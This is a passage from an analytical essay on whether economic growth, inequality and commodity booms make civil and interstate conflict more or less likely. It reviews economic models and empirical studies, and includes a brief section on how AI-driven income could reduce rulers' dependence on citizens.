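Growth can make a contest more wasteful both by enlarging the prize and by exposing disagreement, and the two effects multiply. Suppose that when the valley has 10 coins, the groups want nearly the same things and *s* is 0.8. A contest then wastes one coin. If the treasury grows to 1,000 coins and *s* stays at 0.8, a contest wastes 100. If growth also exposes the groups' disagreement over the hill and *s* falls to zero, a contest wastes 500. Growth would offset these effects only if it also shrank the stake, for example through diminishing returns.

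Sacred stakes are harder to put into such a table. Powell reports Ron Hassner's argument that people often see holy places as indivisible, and Stacie Goddard's argument that a territory comes to look indivisible because of how each side justifies its claim. If Goddard is right, the arguments a group makes during a negotiation could rule out compromises that were possible at the start.

Suppose the Pilgrims hold the hill sacred and no sum would make them accept a smaller chance of having it. They could still settle the dispute peacefully with a coin toss, which gives them the same chance as an evenly matched fight without the losses. But they might refuse if they think gambling with the hill is a sin. If the act of agreeing to a compromise feels as bad to them as losing more than 20 coins, then no split of the treasury in this section's first example would satisfy both groups.

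When only one side holds the stake sacred, growth may help. Suppose the Pilgrims hold a wild hill sacred and the Foresters value it at 80 coins. The Pilgrims can't buy it if they have five coins, but if they have 500 they can, and gladly would. The Foresters still have to trust them to pay. If both groups hold the hill sacred, neither will sell at any price. They can share it, take turns or toss a coin for it, but the loser of a toss will still want the hill as much as before. Growth may then only give that group more coins to spend on fighting.

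## Who gets the growth: relative position and uneven gains

If the Pilgrims and the Foresters both hold the hill sacred, no amount of growth can give it to both, just as it can't give both first place. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch called such goods positional, because their value to one person depends on what other people have. Two of his examples, cited by Lee (2016) in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, are a holiday home in the Hamptons (a fashionable stretch of coast near New York) and a place at Harvard. A country can get rich enough for every family to own a car, but not for every family to have either of these. According to Donald Hirsch's *Some reflections on the positional economy 25 years on*, the idea also covers jobs and other social relationships.

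### A race that costs twice as much

Suppose one house in the valley has the best view, and every family would pay up to a fifth of its yearly income to live there. The richest family earns 100 coins and the next richest earns 90. The second family will bid up to 18 coins, so the richest gets the house for just over 18. If every income doubles, the second family will bid up to 36, and the richest will pay just over 36. The richest family can still buy twice as much of everything else, but the families' ranking hasn't changed.

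The extra 18 coins aren't wasted, since whoever sells the house receives them. But when people compete through effort, the extra effort can be wasted. Suppose two equally rich families each spend a tenth of their income on tutors because a distant college will take only one child from the valley. When both incomes double, both families spend twice as much and the odds are still even. The extra tutoring achieves nothing unless the children learn something useful. Shaharit's *If everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better* (2016), a summary of Hirsch's book, is named after this problem.

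Shaharit adds that people become happier when they get richer than others, but that Western societies as a whole have not become happier as they got richer. The second claim is disputed. Schmidt and Juijn (2021), in *Economic inequality and the long-term future*, describe a long-running debate between researchers who find that life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of national income and others who say this link disappears over long periods.

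Hirsch expected competition for position to take up a growing share of people's spending and to cause more social conflict. Gershuny (1978), in *Standing on each other's shoulders?*, rejected the idea that growth does nothing but raise the price of scarce positional goods. That idea is stronger than the claim Jackson's article *Social Limits to Growth* attributes to Hirsch, which is only that the positional share of consumption is increasing.

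Even the weaker claim may be wrong. It seems natural that people with plenty of ordinary goods would turn to status, but *Are there social limits to growth?* points out that status also gets more expensive when everyone can spend more on it. Suppose a person's status is her own spending on it divided by what others spend on average, *S*, and each unit of status is worth *a* to her. An extra coin for status then adds *a*/*S*. An extra coin for ordinary goods adds *u*′(*c*), the slope of her utility curve when she already consumes *c*. She spends until the two are equal, so if everyone is alike,

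*S* = *a*/*u*′(*c*).

The next table sets *a* so that people with 10 coins spend a tenth of them on status.

| Utility from ordinary goods | Share spent on status with 10 coins | Share with 1,000 coins |
|---|---|---|
| √*c* | 10% | 1% |
| ln *c* | 10% | 10% |
| −1/*c* | 10% | 75% |

On the logarithmic curve, the two effects cancel out. On the −1/*c* curve, abundance made people lose interest in a larger share of the treasury, but here it makes them spend most of their money on outranking each other. Diminishing returns to ordinary goods can therefore reduce conflict over the treasury while increasing competition for rank.

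### Waiting for one's turn

People may also care about others' gains because of what those gains suggest about their own prospects. *The Changing Tolerance for Income Inequality in the Course of Economic Development* (Hirschman and Rothschild, 1973) describes a driver stuck in a tunnel with two lanes going the same way. When the other lane starts to move, she cheers up because she expects hers to move soon. If her lane stays stuck while the other keeps moving, she suspects foul play, and eventually some drivers in her lane cross illegally into the other.

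Hirschman, who wrote the main text, called the first reaction the tunnel effect. A person who knows little about her own prospects takes a neighbour's success as a sign that she may do well too. For a while this outweighs her envy, even if she feels no kindness towards the neighbour.

Suppose the Pilgrims have grown rich from a new road. A Forester thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the road is open to everyone and a 20 per cent chance that it is only for Pilgrims. If it is open, she has a one in four chance each year of getting her turn. Each year without a turn makes it more likely that the road is only for Pilgrims. Another Forester, who distrusts the Pilgrims from the start, puts the chance that the road is open at 20 per cent.

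| Years without a turn | Hopeful Forester's belief that the road is open | Distrustful Forester's belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 69% | 12% |
| 5 | 49% | 6% |
| 10 | 18% | 1% |

Suppose the hopeful Forester supports the present order only while she thinks the road is probably open to her. She then turns against it in the fifth year, although nothing new has happened. Hirschman thought this made the tunnel effect dangerous for rulers, who get no warning that people's patience is running out. He contrasted this pattern with the political scientist James Davies's theory that revolutions come when a sudden downturn follows a long period of improvement.

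The distrustful Forester never goes through the hopeful phase. Hirschman expected this in societies where one ethnic or religious group gets most of the gains, since those left behind will suspect exploitation almost immediately. He also expected people to be less patient where foreigners own most of the new businesses, or where they attribute success to favouritism rather than to luck, which they can hope to have next time.

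Unity can also be dangerous, because people who are willing to wait for their own gains may let inequality grow for longer before they turn against it. Hirschman concluded that more homogeneous countries might be more prone to violent conflict during development unless their leaders were unusually able, but he left historians to check this.

The people who get richer aren't always satisfied either. A newly rich merchant may find that the old families still won't accept him. In Hirschman's account, the situation is most explosive when those left behind lose hope while the newly rich still feel shut out.

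Hirschman's evidence for the hopeful phase includes a 1961 survey in the favelas, the poor settlements of Rio de Janeiro. Nearly half of the residents said their situation had got worse over the previous five years, and another three in ten said it was much the same. Yet most said that industrial growth had benefited people like themselves, usually because friends or other Brazilians had found jobs. A single survey can't show the same people losing patience later. Hirschman relied on cases such as the civil war in Nigeria and the break-up of Pakistan to show that, but by his own argument, countries this divided would hardly have had a hopeful phase.

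Developing Economics' *Revisiting Hirschman's Tunnel Effect and Its Relevance for China* (2018) applies the idea to China, where people seemed generally content with rising inequality, though nobody knew how long that would last. Schmidt and Juijn mention a related hypothesis that inequality makes people in rich countries feel jealous and unfairly treated but may give hope to people in some poorer ones. They cite a study of lower-income countries in Eastern Europe in which inequality was associated with higher life satisfaction.

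### Rapid growth and its losers

Hirschman's drivers in the left lane are no worse off than before, but the economist Mancur Olson, in *Rapid Growth as a Destabilizing Force* (1963), thought fast growth would make many people poorer. A retrospective on the article, published under the same title in The American Interest (2006), lists three reasons he gave. A country has to consume less to invest more, prices often rise faster than wages during a boom, and the gains may go to so few people that the typical income falls while the average rises. If five families earn 10 coins each, and growth raises one family's income to 60 and lowers the others' to 8, the average rises to 18.4 even though four of the five families lose a fifth of their income.

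Olson also argued that growth breaks social ties such as those of family, caste and guild. People who gain wealth find that their prestige and political power have not risen to match, while those who lose ground resent it. Both groups may move to cities, where agitation is easier. He therefore wanted American policy to encourage slow, steady improvement in poor countries instead of giving them large amounts of aid just as their economies took off.

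Olson's examples included Russia before 1917 and Cuba before Castro, both of which had grown quickly. He wrote that even if every period of rapid growth had been unstable, this would not prove that growth caused the instability, since other causes could have been at work. He also thought the hypothesis fitted countries such as the United States and Australia least well, because their institutions had developed amid constant change.

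The American Interest calls the general argument at least half right but some of the evidence silly, such as the rise in the Communist vote in Czechoslovakia in the 1950s, when the government controlled the elections. It also notes that Japan and West Germany grew very fast after 1945 and remained stable, and suggests that clear rules mattered more than the speed of growth.

Olson seems to contradict Benjamin Friedman, who expected growth to make people more tolerant, but they could both be right if what matters is how many people gain. Friedman was writing about growth that raises living standards for a clear majority, and in the example above, four of the five families see no such rise.

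### Inequality between ethnic groups

Hirschman's warning about divided societies is easier to test than his tunnel effect. Influential studies published in the early 2000s found no link between civil war and income inequality, but they measured inequality between individuals with the Gini coefficient, which ignores group membership. Suppose ten families in the valley earn 10 coins each and ten earn 2. The Gini coefficient is the same whether each group has five rich families and five poor ones, or all the rich are Pilgrims and all the poor are Foresters. In the first case, both groups earn the valley's average of 6 coins per family. In the second, the Pilgrims earn 1.67 times the average and the Foresters a third of it.

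In *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethnonationalist Civil War*, Cederman, Weidmann and Gleditsch (2011) compared groups in this second way. They started from a list of 733 politically relevant ethnic groups in 155 countries, with maps of where each group lived. They laid these maps over a global grid of economic output, with cells one degree of latitude and longitude across, and added up the output in each group's area. They then divided this total by the group's population and compared the resulting output per head with the national figure. By this measure, Slovenes and Croats in Yugoslavia were rich and the Albanians of Kosovo were very poor.

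They then looked at whether a rebel organisation had started a war in a group's name, with a significant number of the group's members taking part. They left out groups that dominated the government, because those groups would have been rebelling against themselves, and focused on the years after the Cold War. In very unequal countries, both rich and poor groups fought more often than groups near the average, even after the researchers accounted for each group's access to political power. Exclusion from power also made war more likely.

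A poor group may feel that the state neglects it, while a rich one may feel that it is paying for everyone else. So a boom in one group's region could raise the risk of conflict by adding to both grievances. The study can't show this directly, because its economic data come from a single year, 1990. The researchers assumed that gaps between groups change slowly, so they compared levels of inequality, not the effects of growth. The data are also poor for some countries. In Myanmar, they show hardly any difference between regions, although large differences exist.

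Cederman and colleagues also did not measure grievances. They think members of unequal groups compare themselves with other groups, become resentful and then organise through networks they already have. Sceptics reply that resentment is common everywhere, so it can't explain why only some groups fight.

Other tests have mostly produced similar results. Cederman and colleagues report that Gudrun Østby used household surveys from 39 developing countries and found that social inequality between groups, in education for example, made civil war more likely. The evidence for economic inequality was weaker. A later study of sub-Saharan Africa found stronger evidence for the effects of both social and economic inequality. *Square Pegs in Round Holes* (Buhaug, Cederman and Gleditsch, 2014) also criticizes the measures used in earlier research, arguing that neither the Gini coefficient nor an index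 of ethnic diversity properly captures political exclusion.

### Rulers who do not need their people

Growth can also be uneven because the ruler gets it directly. In political science, a "rentier state" is a country that lives mostly on income from a resource such as oil instead of on taxes. The usual argument is that rulers of such states have little reason to educate citizens or listen to them.

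For the argument to work, oil must also give the ruler more to lose from educating people. Suppose a school costs the valley's ruler 10 coins a year and raises what people produce by 40, of which he takes 12 in tax. The school earns him 2 coins, with or without an oil well. But suppose educated people are also more likely to overthrow him, by one percentage point. If his other revenue is 100 coins, that risk costs him 1 coin on average, so he builds the school. If an oil well adds another 1,000, the risk costs him 11 coins, so he doesn't.

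Oil can also have the opposite effect, because a ruler with more to lose gains more from preventing a revolt. If clinics would make a revolt two percentage points less likely, they are worth 2 coins to a ruler with 100 coins to lose and 22 coins to one with 1,100. His choice therefore depends on whether he is more afraid of neglected people or of educated ones.

Some rulers have shared resource wealth widely, and others have kept it. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) quotes Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of two autocracies that each received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's small circle kept the money. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers build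 welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt.

Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway, their example of a country that escaped, has a state fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen. This evidence supports the claim that oil makes rulers less dependent on their people where institutions are weak. It gives much less support to the idea that oil alone makes people poor. A reader in the online discussion of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and the Congo, another of its examples, differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove anything about institutions.

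### Income from machines instead of people

Drago and Laine think AI that could do almost any job more cheaply than a person would have the same effect as oil, only stronger. Companies would have no reason to hire people, and governments would raise their money from AI companies and the firms that use their systems. In the valley example, oil didn't change the 12 coins of tax that the school brought in. If machines did all the work, the school would no longer raise output, and the ruler would lose his 10 coins even if he had nothing to fear from educated people.

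*The Intelligence Curse* gives two further reasons why this would be worse than oil. Oil runs out, which gives rulers some incentive to develop the rest of the economy, but AI would not run out. Oil states also still need people as soldiers and officials. If machines did those jobs too, and could detect plots, the threat of revolt that produced Oman's clinics would disappear.

If they are right, open conflict might be rare in such a world because most people would have no means of fighting. They could still disagree strongly with how the owners of the machines used the world's resources, but that disagreement would not show up in war statistics.

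One objection is that people will always want humans to do some work, such as teaching. Drago and Laine reply that parents may well want human teachers but won't be able to pay them, and that governments will have no financial reason to pay them instead. Another objection is that voters in a democracy could tax the machines and share the proceeds. Drago and Laine agree that strong democratic institutions can break the curse, but they fear that countries with high taxes would fall behind their competitors. The seriousness of that risk depends on how much the payments would cost. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn calculated that a guaranteed income would take only a small share of output in a far richer world. Growth may therefore remove rulers' selfish reason to support people while making it very cheap to support them out of goodwill.

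The reader who criticised the Norway example also doubted the scenario itself, because it seems to assume that AI stops improving after it can do every job but before it becomes dangerous, and that a handful of roughly equal owners control it. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) says he thinks fears of malicious machines have drawn attention away from the political and economic risks, but also that AI might create a superabundant world with unprecedented human freedom.

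### Inequality and long-run risk

Schmidt and Juijn think inequality within rich countries probably raises existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of permanent damage to humanity's prospects. On their account, the rich can influence institutions to serve their own short-term interests, and people in unequal countries trust each other less, which makes it harder to pay for shared protection. Inequality may also polarise politics. Polarised countries are more prone to conflict, which makes nuclear war or a reckless race to build AI more likely.

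They say openly that the long-term part of their case is "somewhat speculative", but they have more confidence in some steps than in others.

| Step | Evidence they give | How they treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality lowers well-being now | Many surveys of income and life satisfaction | Beyond speculation |
| Inequality slows growth in rich countries | One large comparison of OECD members, with conflicting studies elsewhere | More likely than not |
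| Inequality causes polarisation | Correlations in American politics | Possible in part, perhaps with other causes |
| Capture of institutions by the rich raises existential risk | Research on elite influence, then general reasoning | Speculative |
| Equality helps social science keep up with dangerous technology | General reasoning | So speculative that it appears only in a note |

The evidence that inequality increases polarisation is weaker than it looks. Schmidt and Juijn cite a correlation of up to 0.95 between income inequality and polarisation in the US House of Representatives. But any two things that rise steadily over the same decades will be closely correlated, and they also warn that polarisation might cause inequality or that something else might cause both.

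They are also unsure about growth itself. It gives people more to gain from cooperating, and richer countries suffer fewer deaths in natural disasters. But it can also bring dangerous technologies sooner and put them within reach of more countries. The overall growth rate may be a poor guide to this danger. They suggest that in a new cold war between the United States and China, both economies might grow more slowly as trade collapsed, while their governments developed destructive weapons faster.

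## What resource booms and growth have done to war

A young man's decision to join a militia depends partly on what he could earn by working and what the militia could take. In the valley, doubling the wage halved the number of guards each group kept, while doubling the treasury doubled it. Economists call it an opportunity-cost effect when better pay for peaceful work makes fighting less attractive, and a rapacity effect when a more valuable prize makes seizing it more attractive. Most real booms have both effects, because a more valuable harvest raises the pickers' pay and also gives armed groups more to steal.

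### Which effect wins

Dal Bó and Dal Bó (2008), in *Workers, Warriors, and Criminals*, worked out when each effect is stronger. Their model country has two industries, which we can call coffee and oil, and sells both goods at world prices it can't influence. Coffee relies mostly on labour and oil mostly on capital, such as machinery. Workers can take a job in either industry or fight, which produces nothing but lets them seize some of what the industries make. They move between work and fighting until both pay the same.

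Let *F* be the number of fighters and *A*(*F*) the fraction of output they take. With a wage of *w*, a return of *r* on each unit of capital, and totals of *L* workers and *K* units of capital, work and fighting pay the same when

*A*(*F*)/*F* = *w*/(*rK* + *wL*).

The left side is the fraction of output that each fighter takes, which falls as more people join and get in each other's way. The right side is the wage as a fraction of the total the country would earn if everyone worked. So more people fight when wages fall relative to that total.

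When the price of oil rises, oil firms expand and coffee farms shrink. Oil needs fewer workers for each unit of capital than coffee does, so some workers would be left without a job at the old wage, and the wage falls. Workers then have more to steal and give up less by stealing it, so some of them turn to fighting. When the price of coffee rises, farms need more workers than the oil firms release, so the wage rises faster than total income and some fighters go back to work.

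One of the paper's numerical examples has 100 workers and 100 units of capital. With the price of coffee fixed at 1, its formulas give these results:

| Price of oil | Return on capital ÷ wage | Workers who fight | Share of output they take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.51 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.85 | 0.61 | 11% | 7% |
| 0.90 | 0.73 | 23% | 13% |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 36% | 19% |

In a theoretical model, raising the oil price by about a fifth turns a nearly peaceful country into one where more than a third of the workers fight. Real countries are unlikely to be this sensitive, because workers and machinery can't change industries quickly.

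Better technology in the oil industry works like a higher oil price. In a second example, 10 of the 100 workers fight at first. If the oil industry becomes 5 per cent more productive, about 15 fight, and total output still rises slightly. If the gain is 10 per cent, 26 fight, and total output falls below its original level. Dal Bó and Dal Bó show that the damage can be large enough to leave even the owners of capital worse off.

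Sharing out the oil money equally wouldn't reduce fighting, since people would get their share whether they worked or fought. A wage subsidy would, because only workers would receive it. Owners of capital might even gain from being taxed to fund it, if the fall in theft saved them more than the tax cost.

All this holds only if fighting is more labour-intensive than the economy as a whole, which is more likely for guerrillas with rifles than for an air force.

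The model also gives a reason to distrust simple comparisons between countries. Fighting takes workers away from coffee, so oil will make up a larger share of output in a country at war, even if oil had nothing to do with starting the war. Researchers therefore look for booms that local fighting couldn't have caused, such as those that follow a rise in world prices.

### Coffee and oil in Colombia

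Dube and Vargas (2013), in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, tested the two effects on the war between Colombia's government, left-wing guerrillas and right-wing paramilitaries. A 2008 draft of their paper covers about 900 municipalities from 1988 to 2005. They multiplied the world price of coffee by a measure of how much coffee each municipality grew, and treated oil similarly. They could then check whether violence rose or fell in coffee-growing municipalities, relative to others, when the price of coffee changed.

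Between 1997 and 2003, the price of coffee fell by 68 per cent. The draft estimates that this caused 4 per cent more guerrilla attacks, 7 per cent more paramilitary attacks, 8 per cent more clashes and 6 per cent more casualties in the average coffee municipality than in places without coffee. Between 1998 and 2005, the price of oil rose by 137 per cent. This rise led to 13 per cent more paramilitary attacks in the average oil-producing municipality and 27 per cent more in the average municipality that transported oil.

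Evidence on wages and public revenue supports this explanation. Falling coffee prices lowered rural wages, and both guerrillas and paramilitaries recruited from rural workers. Rising oil prices increased local government revenue, which armed groups could divert. For example, the mayors of six oil municipalities gave a paramilitary group control of over half of their town budgets. Other armed groups repeatedly drilled into the country's main pipeline.

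Coffee and oil differ in other ways, so Dube and Vargas looked at six more exports. Sugar, bananas, palm and tobacco followed the same pattern as coffee, while coal and gold resembled oil. They also checked whether coffee farmers had switched to coca, the plant that cocaine comes from, and brought drug violence to their districts. Satellite images showed no extra coca planting in the coffee region when coffee prices fell.

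The comparison doesn't show how much violence changed across Colombia. If paramilitaries moved to the oil region from other districts, the gap between that region and the others would widen even if the total number of attacks stayed the same. Colombia is also a special case because, as Dube and Vargas note, its war doesn't follow religious, regional or ethnic divisions. The guerrillas said they were fighting for the rural poor and land redistribution, but many observers thought money had become their main motive. So this is good evidence about fighting over income, but much weaker evidence about what a boom does when groups want incompatible things.

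### Mines in Africa

In *This mine is mine!*, Berman, Couttenier and colleagues (2017) divided Africa into squares about 55 kilometres across and recorded whether each square had an active mine and any political violence in each year from 1997 to 2010. They covered 14 minerals and counted riots and attacks on civilians as well as battles. They then compared violence in the same mining area between years when the world price of its main mineral was high and years when it was low, after allowing for anything that affected the whole country in a given year.

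When a mineral's price rose by one standard deviation, roughly a typical swing, the chance of violence in a mining area rose by about a third, from 16.9 to 22.5 per cent. Berman and colleagues estimate that the long rise in mineral prices over the period accounts for 14 to 24 per cent of the average level of violence in African countries.

They say most scholars attribute that rise mainly to demand from fast-growing economies such as China and India. If so, growth in Asia made violence more likely in parts of Africa, an effect that a study of growth and conflict within China or India alone would miss.

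In the years after a rebel group captured a mining area, its fighting elsewhere roughly tripled, which suggests that income from the mine paid for the war. Rebels can profit from a mine without running it. In 2003 and 2004, the mining company AngloGold Ashanti gave money and transport to an armed group that controlled a gold-rich district in the eastern Congo.

Berman and colleagues also found that mining caused less violence in countries with less religious division. One possible reason, as in the earlier contest example, is that a group loses more when a rival controls the money if the two would spend it on different things. But religious division is a crude measure of how far people's aims differ, and people of different faiths may also trust each other less or find it easier to recruit along religious lines. Mining also caused less violence in less corrupt countries, while democracy and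 the rule of law made little difference.

These data make it hard to tell why a price rise leads to violence. Berman and colleagues list six routes by which minerals could increase conflict, including a richer prize, easier financing for rebels, anger about pollution, and migration into mining areas. They also list the opportunity-cost effect, which would reduce conflict. Their estimate of the price effect is the sum of all these effects. The finding about captured mines supports the financing route in particular, but it doesn't rule out the others.

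### Forty-six natural experiments

*Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?* (Blair, Christensen and Rudkin, 2021) combined 46 natural experiments, which are studies that use a change from outside, such as a new world price, in place of an experiment the researchers set up themselves. Over 350 quantitative studies have examined the question, but the paper excluded most of them because few isolated price changes in this way. It found that, on average across all commodities, price changes had no effect on the likelihood of conflict.

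That average combines positive and negative effects. The results below come from a 2020 draft of the analysis and cover the 37 studies with enough information to put on a common scale. An estimate of 0.010 means that when prices rise by one standard deviation, conflict rises by a hundredth of a standard deviation. The simple average gives more weight to precise estimates. The other average allows the true effect to differ from place to place, so it is a better guide to places nobody has studied.

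| Commodity | Estimates | Simple average | Average if true effects vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm products | 45 | −0.021 | −0.009 (not significant) |
| Oil and gas | 13 | +0.010 | +0.010 |
| Minerals from small-scale digging | 16 | +0.004 | +0.004 (borderline) |
| Minerals from commercial mines | 4 | 0.000 (not significant) | +0.003 (not significant) |
| Several types together | 10 | +0.004 (not significant) | +0.006 (not significant) |

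The results for oil and farm products have the signs that Dal Bó and Dal Bó predicted. The oil result is more secure because it is the same under both methods. The effect for farm products shrinks by more than half and is no longer statistically significant under the method that lets the effect vary.

Some of that variation fits the theory. One study found that higher banana prices made conflict worse only where large plantations grew the fruit, not where small farms with many workers did. But researchers rarely measure how much labour a crop needs, so they risk explaining away results that don't fit.

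Higher prices for minerals mined on a small scale, such as gold and diamonds, appear to increase fighting slightly. Labour alone doesn't easily explain this, because small-scale miners use hardly any machinery, so higher prices should raise their pay and reduce fighting. Blair and colleagues suggest the reason is that these minerals are easy to loot. Diamonds are light and valuable, and diamond fields can be too large to guard. Commercial mines are harder to rob, which may be why higher prices for what they produce show no effect on fighting, but four estimates are too few to settle this. Berman and colleagues found mining violence mainly around foreign-owned mines.

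The size of the effects is also uncertain. Blair and colleagues calculate from their estimate for farm products that a 190 per cent rise in coffee prices from 1993 to 1998 cut attacks in the coffee areas of Peru and Colombia by 55 per cent. The later collapse in prices was about as large in proportion, since prices nearly tripled during the rise and fell to about a third during the collapse. Yet Dube and Vargas estimate in a draft that the collapse raised attacks in Colombia by only 4 to 7 per cent.

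### Does this apply to full-scale civil war?

Most of these studies count fairly small conflicts. Only one study in the meta-analysis, by Bazzi and Blattman, looked at farm prices and the start of civil wars, and it found little effect. Ciccone (2025), in *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War*, argues that this was because of how Bazzi and Blattman measured prices.

A country usually exports several crops, so researchers combine their prices into an index, weighted by each crop's share of export income. Suppose a country earns half of its export income from coffee, at a price of 100, and half from cocoa, at a price of 50. The index is 75. If unrest then drives farmers off the coffee plantations, coffee's share might fall to 30 per cent. The index would drop to 65, a fall of 13 per cent, even though neither price has changed. Bazzi and Blattman used export shares from a few years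 earlier, but this only partly solves the problem, because unrest can disrupt exports well before a war begins.

Ciccone reanalysed their data on 118 low- and middle-income countries from 1957 to 2007, counting only wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year. When he kept each country's export shares fixed, a rise of one standard deviation in farm prices reduced the chance of a civil war starting by about 30 per cent. When he let the shares change over time, the effect was less than half as large and not statistically significant. Fixed shares seem the better choice for isolating the effect of prices, but the finding is less secure because it depends on that choice.

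In Ciccone's data, higher prices for oil, gas and minerals mostly had no significant effect on the start of civil wars. This could be because he combined them in one index. He cites a study by Andersen and colleagues of 132 countries between 1962 and 2009, in which higher oil prices made conflict worse where most of the oil was on land and reduced it where most was offshore. Rebels can tap a pipeline or hold an oil town to ransom, but they can't easily reach a platform at sea, so the government still receives the offshore money and can spend it on soldiers or public services. If this result is right, a boom's effect on war depends on who can physically get at the money, as well as on how many workers the industry employs.

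### Drought and recruits

Rainfall, like world prices, is an outside force on people's incomes. Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti (2004), in *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, used it to study whether poor economic growth causes civil war. This is hard to tell from growth figures alone, because war damages the economy and investors may leave when they see one coming. War doesn't change rainfall, however, and in the median African country farmers irrigated only 1 per cent of cropland, so a dry year tended to be bad for the whole economy.

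A study of 41 African countries from 1981 to 1999 estimated how much of each year's growth came from changes in rainfall, then tested whether conflict followed when rain had pushed growth down. A drop of five percentage points in growth raised the chance of civil conflict the next year by more than 12 percentage points. This is a large effect, given that these countries were in conflict in 27 per cent of the years studied. To the researchers' surprise, the effect was no weaker in richer or more democratic African countries, and no stronger in ethnically diverse ones.

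The method assumes that rain affects conflict only by changing incomes. That assumption would fail if, for example, floods blocked the roads an army needs. Miguel and colleagues tried to rule out such alternatives.

The main dispute has been about how to measure a dry year. Miguel and colleagues used the change in rainfall from one year to the next. Ciccone challenged this in a 2011 comment because rainfall tends to return to normal after an unusual year. Suppose a country usually gets 1,000 millimetres of rain, but gets 1,200 one year and 1,000 the next. Rainfall has dropped by 17 per cent, but only to its usual level. If a conflict then breaks out, it might have more to do with the earlier wet year than with drought.

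Ciccone claimed in 2010 that higher rainfall was associated with more conflict. Miguel and Satyanath replied in *Understanding Transitory Rainfall Shocks, Economic Growth and Civil Conflict* (2010) that his results came from incorrect code, outdated conflict data and questionable statistics. In *Re-examining Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (2011), they reported that their original finding also held when they used the amount of rain instead of the change in rainfall. Ciccone still disagreed, and set out the remaining differences in *Estimating the Effect of Transitory Economic Shocks on Civil Conflict* (2011). The rainfall result is therefore weak evidence on its own, but evidence from farm prices supports the same conclusion without relying on rainfall.

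### Willing recruits or weak governments

Poor countries have more civil wars than rich ones. Miguel and colleagues call this the most robust finding of the earlier research, but researchers disagree about the reason. In *Greed and Grievance in Civil War* (2004), the economists Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler stress that young men with poor prospects on farms or in regular jobs give up little by joining a rebellion. Collier and Hoeffler found that civil wars were more common in countries with low incomes, slow growth, few boys in secondary school and heavy dependence on raw material exports. Democracy didn't make war less likely, which they took as evidence that political grievances matter less than economic opportunities.

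Fearon and David Laitin, in *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (2003), put more emphasis on the government. On their account, a poor state has a weak army and bad roads, so it can't stop a small rebellion from growing. They also found more civil wars in mountainous countries, where rebels can hide. Mountains don't affect farmers' wages, so this finding favours their explanation.

If government weakness is the main problem, a windfall for the treasury should bring peace even if it creates few jobs, but if the main problem is recruits' low wages, only a boom that raises wages should bring peace. The average result for oil counts against the first prediction, but the result for offshore oil supports it. Both results measure short-run effects, and a government may need many years to turn oil money into a better army or more roads.

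Miguel and colleagues see the explanations as complementary. A weak state leaves a country vulnerable to war, and a bad year makes it easier to recruit fighters. This would explain why a country can stay poor and peaceful for decades and then fall into war after a drought.

Grievances play little role in either account, but this may partly reflect how researchers measured them. Even Cederman and colleagues, who found that inequality between ethnic groups played a role, had no data on what the groups wanted.

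Throughout this literature, researchers know the price of coffee in a given year and the number of attacks in a given district, but rarely have any record of what the fighters or their neighbours thought the country should be like. Ethnic and religious diversity are poor substitutes for that record, because two religious groups may both want jobs and safe streets, and people who share a religion may disagree bitterly about land reform. The studies would also miss any disagreement that wealth brought out but that did not lead to violence.

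The price studies also compare a place with itself in good and bad years. They show what happens when a family earns more because coffee is expensive this year, but not what happens when a country grows rich over three generations. For that, we have to rely on comparisons between rich and poor countries, which differ in many other ways too.

### Wars between states

In wars between states, armies often rely heavily on ships, aircraft and armour, so the supply of cheap recruits may matter less, but the resources to be won can still matter. *The Geography of Interstate Resource Wars* (Caselli, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) found that oil made conflict between neighbouring countries more likely after the Second World War, especially when it lay close to their shared border.

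General economic growth might have the opposite effect. In *The Capitalist Peace*, Erik Gartzke (2007) argued that states are less likely to fight when they are economically developed, have open financial markets and have similar foreign policy goals. An invader can seize a mine, but a modern economy depends on skills and business relationships that are hard to take by force, so buying from a rich neighbour usually makes more sense than conquering it. Open markets also help governments avoid wars that start when a rival mistakes a serious threat for a bluff. If investors respond to a threat by withdrawing their money and the government stands by the threat anyway, its rival learns that the threat is serious before any fighting starts.

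But a richer state can also afford to send its forces further. Gartzke therefore expected development to reduce conflict between neighbours and increase it between distant states. Two rich countries may not want each other's land but still clash over who governs a third. In the terms of Esteban, Mayoral and Ray, development makes private prizes such as land less worth fighting for, but public prizes such as political control remain.

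Unlike most researchers in this field, Gartzke measured disagreement, using how similarly two governments voted at the United Nations. Governments that voted alike fought each other less. This fits the idea that differences in aims matter even when both sides are rich. But votes also reflect alliances and diplomatic pressure, and they are weak evidence of what ordinary citizens value.

Gartzke's most disputed claim is that these factors, rather than democracy itself, explain why democracies seldom fight each other. In *Statistical Critiques of the Democratic Peace*, Allan Dafoe (2011) traced this result to the exclusion of some communist countries and of years before 1966, to Gartzke's regional controls, and to a mistake in how Gartzke accounted for the passage of time. Dafoe concluded that the link between democracy and peace was still one of the most robust in international relations. His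 criticism does not settle whether development also promotes peace.

A more general objection is that markets could be a result of peace as much as a cause of it, since companies are reluctant to invest in a country that expects an invasion. And Europe's governments went to war in 1914 even though trade and finance tied their economies closely together.

### When scarcity raises the prize

Gartzke's argument barely covers resources that an invader can seize. Acemoglu, Golosov and colleagues (2012) modelled these in *A Dynamic Theory of Resource Wars*. In their model, one country sells a finite resource to another, which can also arm itself, invade and take whatever is left. As the resource gets scarcer, there is less to take, but each unit is worth more.

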